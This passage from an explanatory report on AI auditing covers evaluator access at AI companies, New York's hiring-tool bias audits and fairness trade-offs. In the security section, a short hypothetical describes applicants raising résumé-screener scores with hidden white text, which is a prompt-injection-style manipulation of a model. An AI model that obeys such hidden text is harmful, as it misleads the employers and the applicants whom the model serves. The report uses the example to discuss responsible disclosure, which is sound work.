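Companies worry most openly about trade secrets. Charnock and Tlaie's group explain that an evaluator can use output probabilities to infer a model's size and parts of its design, and that details of how a company selects its training data could help a competitor copy it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that AI companies feared evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to rivals, citing people familiar with talks between the two groups.

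A separate objection is that giving auditors access could compromise the privacy of customers and members of the public. The résumé vendor's logs contain work histories and perhaps health information that the applicants never agreed to share with an auditor.

Wider access can also create security risks. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could run it without its safeguards, and a leaked report on how to bypass those safeguards would help attackers.

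All three concerns are reasonable, but they don't justify refusing access altogether. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They also point out that Google, while lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, claimed without evidence that there would always be better ways to check a system than examining its source code. A company that objects to sharing its weights may still have no good reason to withhold its test results.

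Disputes over secrecy are hardest to settle when the secret information is also evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. If the résumé vendor's secret formula penalises career breaks, an auditor can't explain the fault without revealing part of the formula.

### Secure ways to give access

A company can give an auditor remote access by keeping the model on its own servers and letting the auditor run analyses there. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. Some results would still let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model, so the company needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone has to rule on the objections. The auditor also has to trust that the company has connected the right model and returned the results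 unchanged.

Auditors can work on site in a secure room at the company, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, with supervision, vetting and limits on what they can take away. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request.

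Real arrangements so far give narrower access. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, four outside organisations will take part in its pilot. One of them, the non-profit research lab Transluce, described the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a few models, selected internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they can see anything more. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

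OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that the company's new AI safety programme falls far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research has a longer placement, with six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. That right is valuable because evaluators can report a refused request, but they can't request documents they don't know exist, so readers must still trust that OpenAI selected the material fairly.

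Non-disclosure agreements and cooling-off periods discourage auditors from leaking secrets, but auditors still remember what they learned at one company when they visit the next. Reuters reports that the parties have discussed banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

These terms also require the public to trust the auditor, because nobody else can see the evidence, so it matters who decides what to cut. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a narrower right to redact, under which a company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. AI Evaluator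 Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for full editorial control and openness about the access evaluators received.

Auditors also need to keep their tests private, since a test loses much of its value once the auditee has seen the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that neither current nor proposed arrangements give both sides enough privacy, and that evaluators' privacy has been particularly neglected. On-site review may reduce evaluators' privacy further. Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI provides, and according to Reuters, another measure under discussion is to have company employees watch evaluators work.

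**Cryptographic and hardware methods.** A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run the auditor's test on the company's model without showing either side the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The résumé vendor could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular impact ratio while keeping the model and the applicants' data secret.

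Charnock and Tlaie's group think these tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. Brundage and colleagues also think the highest assurance levels, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception, are not yet feasible. Users of an enclave must trust its manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof can be mathematically valid but cover the wrong model or an unrepresentative set of applicants, so somebody would have to check that employers are using the model that was tested, and on similar applicants.

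## How do bias audits measure unfair effects, and what have New York's found?

An auditor can calculate every figure that New York City requires from each applicant's result, sex and race, without seeing the model. The city's published audits still have serious gaps, partly because employers don't know the sex or race of many applicants and partly because the required figures can miss a real disadvantage.

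### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through a stage of hiring. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Dividing each rate by the higher one, 0.5, gives impact ratios of 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

That puts women exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule. If 39 of them had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78, which would count as a warning sign. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites federal guidelines of 1978 for the rule and quotes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, as calling it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio below 0.8 may be able to show that the tool measures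 something the job requires, and one with a higher ratio can still lose a discrimination case.

The auditor also has to check whether being selected is good or bad for applicants. Two of the tools in Gerchick and colleagues' study, including a plagiarism detector from the company HackerRank, "select" people for an unwelcome reason. The group that such a tool flags most often has an impact ratio of 1, and the group it flags least often has the lowest ratio. A reader who assumed that selection was good would wrongly conclude that the tool favored the group it flagged most often.

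### Scores and cut-offs

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, New York's rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median (middle) score of the whole sample. The auditor then calculates impact ratios as before.

This method could miss the gap in the résumé software. Suppose 250 of the 500 men and 250 of the 500 women score above the median. Both scoring rates are 0.5, so the impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.67. The two ratios can differ this much if men's scores are more spread out than women's.

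Using the median lets auditors produce a single figure for a tool even though its customers choose different cut-offs. But an employer with 1,000 applications is unlikely to interview the 500 people who score above the median. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring the gap at every point in the range of scores. For the résumé software, that would show the ratio falling as employers became more selective.

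### Chance, small groups and combined groups

A gap between two groups can also arise by chance. If the software were equally likely to advance men and women, a gap at least as large as 50 out of 100 for one group and 40 out of 100 for the other would still appear in about 16 per cent of samples. Statisticians usually call a gap statistically significant when chance would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time, so this gap isn't significant. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, chance would produce such a gap in fewer than one in 100,000 samples. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases.

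A statistically significant gap can still be small. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women advance, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the impact ratio is 0.96. An auditor should therefore report both the ratio and how likely chance alone is to produce a gap at least that large, although Local Law 144 requires only the ratio.

Chance affects selection rates most in small groups. If four Native Hawaiians apply and one advances, their selection rate is 0.25, and one more success would double it. The city lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids publishing very unreliable figures, but the smallest groups may then never find out how a tool treats them.

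Auditors in New York must also combine sex with race or ethnicity, because a disadvantage can be hard to see when they examine each separately. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| White women | 100 | 48 | 0.48 |
| Black men | 100 | 46 | 0.46 |
| Black women | 100 | 36 | 0.36 |

Altogether, 96 of 200 men and 84 of 200 women advance, so the impact ratio for women is 0.88. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Neither figure is below 0.8, but the ratio for Black women compared with white men is 0.72.

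But combining categories makes each group smaller and creates more comparisons. Seven categories of race or ethnicity and two of sex make 14 combined groups. Even a tool that treats everybody alike could easily have a low ratio for one of them by chance.

### Wrongly rejected and wrongly advanced applicants

The impact ratio takes no account of whether applicants could do the job. Three other measures do:

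- The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool advances.
- The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects.
- Precision is the share of advanced applicants who are qualified.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 men and 60 of the 100 women in the first example were qualified:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 50 | 40 |
| Advanced and qualified | 45 | 36 |
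| False positive rate | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| False negative rate | 15 of 60 (25%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Precision | 45 of 50 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

Qualified women were much more likely than qualified men to miss out on an interview. An employer that looked only at the people it interviewed would not see this difference, because 90 per cent of the men and 90 per cent of the women in that group were qualified.

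Now suppose that only 48 of the women were qualified, and that the software still advanced 36 of them and 4 others. Their false negative rate would be 12 out of 48, or 25 per cent, the same as for men. The impact ratio would still be 0.8, so an auditor can't tell from it whether a tool overlooks good candidates from one group or reflects a difference in applicants' qualifications, which earlier discrimination might explain. The false positive rates would also be further apart, at 8 and 12.5 per cent, since an imperfect tool can't generally equalise all three measures when one group has a larger share of qualified applicants.

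Somebody also has to decide who was qualified. An employer can see how well the people it hires perform, but not how those it rejects would have performed. It could ask recruiters to reassess the rejected applicants, but the recruiters may have the same biases as the software. Local Law 144 doesn't require any of these three measures, and impact ratios are much easier to calculate.

### What missing data can hide

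Applicants often don't give their sex or race. Under New York's rules, the auditor leaves these people out of the calculation and reports how many there were. Suppose 250 of 500 men, 180 of 400 women and 60 of 200 people who didn't state their sex advance. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.45 for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.9.

The result could change a great deal if the auditor knew their sex. In the worst case for women, all 60 who advanced were men and the other 140 were women:

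- 310 of 560 men advanced, a rate of 0.55.
- 180 of 540 women advanced, a rate of 0.33.
- The impact ratio for women was 0.60.

In the opposite case, all 60 were women and the other 140 were men. Then 240 of 460 women and 250 of 640 men advanced, so men had the lower selection rate, with an impact ratio of 0.75. The published figure of 0.9 is therefore consistent with a large disadvantage for either sex.

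Both extremes are unlikely, and if the 200 people resembled the other applicants, the ratio would stay close to 0.9. But only 30 per cent of them advanced, compared with 48 per cent of those who gave their sex, so they probably differed from the others. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to make this kind of comparison and publish the range of possible ratios.

### How many employers posted audits

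In autumn 2023, about four months after enforcement of Local Law 144 began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits as a job seeker might. They checked the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that only 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

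Most of the sample came from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for jobs in shops or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

The audits and notices were hard to find, even for students trained to recognise them. On average, the students clicked through 19 pages looking for an audit and 17 looking for a notice. Some employers put the documents at the bottom of the website or among privacy notices and diversity reports. Less than a third of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits. None of the audit reports explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

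Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on a longer search and found more. By early November 2024, they had collected 44 reports from 31 employers and vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. About 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies had an audit, although one industry report found that more than 98 per cent used software to track applicants. Much of that software may not be a covered tool, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how many audits might be missing.

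### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

An employer may have no audit on its website because it doesn't use an automated tool, or because it uses one but gives other factors at least as much weight. Wright and colleagues add that the employer may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or may have decided to keep it private. Only some of these would break the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied.

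They also surveyed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed the survey replied that the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but used them elsewhere. The replies show that employers rely heavily on the law's definition of a covered tool. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its software was outside the law. The survey can't show how many employers the law covers, because there were so few replies and no way to check them.

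Employers also have a financial reason not to publish a bad result. The city can fine an employer at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published impact ratio of 0.67 could help the plaintiffs. Wright and colleagues suggest that a company's lawyers might therefore consider it safer to break the city's law than to post the audit. No federal body had offered employers protection from liability for publishing one.

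There is some evidence that this happens. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that removed an audit with impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't reply when they asked about the removal, and it may have stopped using the tool.

The published figures also look surprisingly good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, whereas auditors in the companion study thought many, and possibly most, tools on the market would fall below it. Employers may have withheld their worst audits. Or vendors may have adjusted their tools to stay above 0.8, which would be a real improvement, at least on this measure. The auditors' impressions are also weaker evidence than a count, particularly since auditors benefit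 if people think hiring tools need auditing.

### What the published audits contained

The results were less favourable in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, where 53 per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier finding less than it seems to, because an audit can contain more than a dozen ratios and only one has to be low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of white applicants.

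Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for stronger rules on hiring software. The team has published its data and code, so anyone can check the counts.

In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, unknown applicants far outnumbered known ones. The researchers calculated how much this could matter by assuming, for each group, that all the unknown applicants belonged to it. They worked out the group's impact ratio if every unknown applicant had failed, and again if every one had advanced, leaving the other groups' rates unchanged.

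In the earlier example, this would mean adding all 200 unknown applicants to the 400 women. If none of the 200 had advanced, the women's selection rate would be 180 out of 600, or 0.30, and the impact ratio would be 0.60. If all 200 had advanced, the rate would be 380 out of 600, or 0.63, and the ratio would be 1.27.

By this method, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Both percentages measure how often an audit with a satisfactory ratio had failed to rule out an unsatisfactory one, not how many tools are biased.

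New York City allows an auditor to combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that has used the tool before must contribute its own records, but a reader often can't tell how much of the data comes from that employer's records. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from 500 men and 500 women. One interviews 60 men and 40 women, and the other nine each interview 50 men and 50 women. The first employer's impact ratio is 0.67, but the ratio for all ten together is 0.96, and the first employer can post the combined figure.

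Pooling data from several employers can legitimately help a small employer, which may have too few applicants for a useful calculation. But pooling probably explains why JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted some identical results for tools made by the vendor HireVue. A JetBlue applicant would learn little from those results about JetBlue's own hiring.

Auditors may use test data, meaning anything other than records of real use, when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. About 16 per cent of the reports were based on test data, 75 per cent were based on real records, and the other 9 per cent were unclear about which they used. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Those scores were unrelated to anyone's sex or race, so the audit couldn't show how the tool treats people. In another, every group had exactly the same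 selection rate.

More than half the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Most of these were audits of HireVue tools by DCI Consulting Group. DCI's way of combining data sometimes led it to divide by the rate of a group that wasn't the most selected, which can hide a low ratio. For example, if three groups have selection rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the third group's ratio should be 0.6, but dividing by the second group's rate gives 0.75.

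Auditors also left out impact ratios for the smallest groups, as the rules permit. Wright and colleagues found that 20 per cent of the ratios in their sample were missing for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 86 per cent of the audits lacked the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires, and 62 per cent didn't identify the job.

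An employer must have a new audit every year to keep using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits. Employers often posted the new audit at the old one's web address, so anyone who hadn't saved the old one could no longer compare the two.

Companies nevertheless made confident claims about these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group or mention whether any data was missing. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when it didn't know the sex or race of most applicants, and the researchers found no published "fail" from it.

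Auditors can fairly say that they don't control most of this. The law applies to employers, but the vendor usually has the model and much of the data. Auditors in the companion study said they had serious difficulty getting what they needed. Leaving out applicants whose demographics are unknown, pooling records and using the median are all lawful, and Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of the problems to breaches of the rules. The auditors also worried that the rules let less scrupulous firms choose favourable data.

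### The State Comptroller's check on the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

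Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would probably benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures.

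The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, so all of them had published something. The Comptroller's finding is therefore little evidence about employers that posted no audit. The 17 problems were only potential violations, and some companies may have been able to justify them. Still, ordinary disagreement doesn't easily explain the difference between one and 17. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether there were violations.

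The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but many test complaints failed to get through. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. She said it had received few complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach". In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations.

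The lack of resources is a reasonable explanation for weak enforcement, but the number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying. Most test calls were misrouted, and real applicants have an even harder time complaining, since they may not know that software scored them or whether the law covers it.

According to Timko and Schmidt, the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, more help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

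The department declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential problems, though it might look at some of them. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it could do so and rarely did. The department therefore refused because of its priorities, and this matters because applicants are poorly placed to discover that an audit is missing or inadequate.

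### What the city has changed since

Samuel Levine became the department's commissioner in early 2026. He previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies published in November by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division that can handle investigations involving complex data. It includes algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

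Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

These changes deal with the shortage of money and expertise that Mayuga described, and they make it riskier for an employer to hide an unfavourable audit. But stricter enforcement wouldn't make the published ratios much more informative, because an auditor can follow the rules and still leave out a third of the applicants.

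Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit audits to a public register before using a tool, and keep old audits available. They also want auditors to cover characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would remove most of the doubt about who has to publish an audit, but it would also cover employers that barely use the scores.

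They also want employers to report on the alternative to the software. An applicant who sees an impact ratio of 0.85 for a résumé screener cannot tell whether the recruiters who would otherwise read her application treat women better or worse than the software does.

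## How do auditors weigh requirements that conflict?

When an auditor finds that a vendor's résumé-screening software overlooks qualified women, the vendor may say that fixing this would make something else worse. That trade-off may be unavoidable in any such software, or it may exist only in the version the vendor built. The auditor has to find out which before judging whether the vendor's choice was reasonable.

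### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica accused COMPAS, the program that US courts use to predict reoffending, of racial bias. As Chouldechova (2017) recounts in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to have received a low-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend.

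ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates, while Northpointe compared precision. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, at 4 on a ten-point scale, and preferred 7. Precision was about equal and the error rates were unequal at both cut-offs.

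### Why equal precision can force unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that this combination was no accident. Suppose a share *p* of a group will reoffend, which statisticians call the base rate. The program correctly labels some of these people high-risk, namely *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. If its precision is PPV, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong high-risk labels for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group with a wrong label. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who will not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

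FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If precision and the false negative rate are the same in two groups but the base rate differs, the false positive rates must differ too. Here is an example with a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Will reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 700 | 280 |
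| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 175 | 70 |
| Will not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

People who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be labelled high-risk if they are in the first group than if they are in the second. A court could reduce the first group's false positive rate to 4.4 per cent by labelling far fewer of its members high-risk. But if precision stayed at 0.8, the program would miss 82.5 per cent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 30 per cent in the other group. Precision, the false positive rate and the share of reoffenders missed can all be equal across the two groups only if there are no false positives.

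In Broward County, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had equal precision and equal false negative rates for both groups, those base rates would make its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The real gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. An auditor can use the formula this way to work out how much of a gap comes from the base rates and how much from the developer's choice of cut-off.

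Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.6, 60 per cent reoffend.
- Balance for the positive class: people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who won't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

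A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so it would still apply if a court replaced the program with a judge who estimates risk.

But auditors should also check the base rates, because "reoffending" usually means a new arrest. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ by more than the real ones, and some of the gap that seems unavoidable will come from the records.

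### Accuracy against equal outcomes

Developers often say that narrowing a gap between groups would make their model less accurate. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) explains when this has to be true. A decision rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule does better on one goal without doing worse on the other, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such rules. A developer whose model is on the frontier has to give up some accuracy to make it fairer, but if the model is below the frontier, the developer could improve both.

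For yes-or-no decisions, Wilms and Heitz show that the frontier depends on the population, on what each side gains or loses from a decision, and on the chosen measure of fairness. It doesn't depend on the kind of model, so the résumé vendor can't defend a gap by saying its type of software always produces one. An auditor can estimate the frontier from how the chances of success are distributed within each group, without needing the best possible prediction for each person.

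Rules on the frontier generally set a different cut-off for each group, which US law may treat as deliberate discrimination. For some measures of fairness, the frontier also includes rules that choose the less promising members of a group over the more promising ones. For example, a bank could equalize repayment rates between two groups of borrowers by lending to riskier applicants in the group that repays more reliably, and an auditor who looked only at those rates would approve.

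Many developers can narrow a gap without losing accuracy, because equally accurate models often select different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model "almost always exists". Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) make a more careful case in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They prove that models with smaller gaps exist in most reasonable settings, but also that finding one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. When they randomly generated alternative models from real datasets, some had smaller gaps on new data, and a few of these were no less useful. The vendor's claim that accuracy and fairness conflict is therefore credible only if the vendor has looked for alternatives.

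### Privacy against bias testing

Looking for the career-break problem puts applicants' privacy at risk, because the auditor needs their real records and has to know their sex. Testing with paired résumés from invented applicants avoids this risk.

EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data such as ethnic origin, health and religion, but not to sex or age. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use these categories to look for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. The legislators reasoned that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, and from systems outside the high-risk list, such as some tools that score applications for public permits.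 According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the conditions in the new Article 4a. An organisation may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must pseudonymise and secure the data, control who sees it, and record why it was needed. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked for such use to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review (2026). The final wording keeps the necessity test but applies it to far more organisations.

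An employer in the EU that uses the résumé software may now have a legal basis for testing whether the software disadvantages applicants from an ethnic minority. The employer still needs to know applicants' ethnicity, and the extension doesn't require it to test. Another condition bars other parties from accessing the data, which could make an external auditor's work difficult. The employer could instead run the auditor's tests itself and share only the totals for each group, but the auditor would have to trust those totals.

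### Disclosure against security

Suppose a red team finds that applicants can raise their scores by hiding the job advertisement in white text. If the auditor publishes this at once, every applicant can use the trick. If the vendor can fix the fault in two weeks, the auditor can publish after that. If the vendor has no fix, the conflict between transparency and security lasts longer.

Vendors also cite security to withhold information that would be of little use to an attacker. An impact ratio or a list of the groups the auditor tested doesn't help anyone cheat. The EU's 2019 guidelines, which PANELFIT's *Ethical principles* summarises, don't require companies to publish their business models or intellectual property to be auditable. An auditor can see the full evidence while the public gets the findings. For each omission, the auditor should ask who could misuse the information, and how.

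### The procedure in the 2019 guidelines

The guidelines also contain a procedure for handling trade-offs. For the résumé vendor, deciding whether to remove career breaks from its model, it would work like this:

1. Identify the interests and values in conflict. Here they are women's access to interviews and the employer's wish to interview the best candidates.
2. Assess the risk that each option poses to ethical principles, including fundamental rights.
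3. Choose an option and explain the reasons.
4. Document the decision, which the vendor could do in its risk register.
5. Make the person who decides answerable for the choice.
6. Keep reviewing whether it is still appropriate, and change the system if necessary.
7. If no option is ethically acceptable, do not develop or use the system in that form.

An auditor can check most of this from documents and interviews. The last step means a vendor can't defend its choice by arguing that it had to release something and chose the least bad version. But the guidelines don't define an acceptable trade-off, so two vendors could follow every step and choose opposite models.

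### Choosing between three models

Suppose the vendor is choosing between three models and tests each on the same 500 men and 500 women. Each model can select 100 of these people for interview, and recruiters then judge how many of the 100 are qualified. All the figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women interviewed | 60 and 40 | 54 and 46 | 51 and 49 |
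| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qualified, out of 100 interviewed | 80 | 79 | 86 |
| Data used | Résumé | Résumé without career breaks | Résumé and two years of social media posts |

The simplest way to choose is to set minimums. If the vendor requires an impact ratio of 0.8 and 75 qualified interviewees, A fails and the other two pass. Minimums are easy to audit and prevent a vendor from making up for a serious fault with good results elsewhere. But they don't rank the models that pass, and a small change can decide the outcome. If the vendor required 80 qualified interviewees and banned data from outside the application, no model would pass, though B would be only one interviewee short.

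Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that fixed minimums such as the four-fifths rule cause false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. If an employer interviews 5,000 of 50,000 men and 4,050 of 50,000 women, the impact ratio is 0.81, which passes, although 950 fewer women than men get interviews. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and show when there is too little data to detect a gap.

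Another way is to give each model a weighted score. Suppose the vendor multiplies the impact ratio by 100, uses the number of qualified interviewees as it stands, and rates privacy at 90 for A and B and 20 for C. With equal weights, A scores 79, B scores 85 and C scores 67, so B wins. If privacy counts for 10 per cent and the other two for 45 per cent each, A scores 75, B scores 83 and C scores 84, so C wins. C wins whenever privacy counts for less than about 11 per cent. The vendor could easily pick the weights after seeing which model they put first. An auditor should ask when the vendor set the weights, and recalculate the scores with different ones.

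Courts in Europe use a proportionality test when a measure interferes with a right. They ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would work, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. EU law has a similar test for employers whose neutral-looking rules disadvantage one sex. Finding good candidates is a legitimate aim, and all three models help achieve it. Model A would probably fail because model B finds almost as many qualified people with a much smaller gap. Model C finds seven more than B, but the vendor would have to justify reading the posts of 1,000 people, most of whom won't get an interview.

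Unlike weighted scores, this test requires reasons that others can challenge, but judges can disagree about the last step. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch system for identifying possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law behind SyRI didn't strike a fair balance, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites the case in its audit of a public employment agency.

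### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In the United States, a court may ask whether a less discriminatory model was available. Laufer and colleagues describe the three steps of a "disparate impact" case, which doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice affects groups unequally. The defendant then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. Finally, the plaintiff can offer an alternative that would meet the need equally well with a smaller gap between groups.

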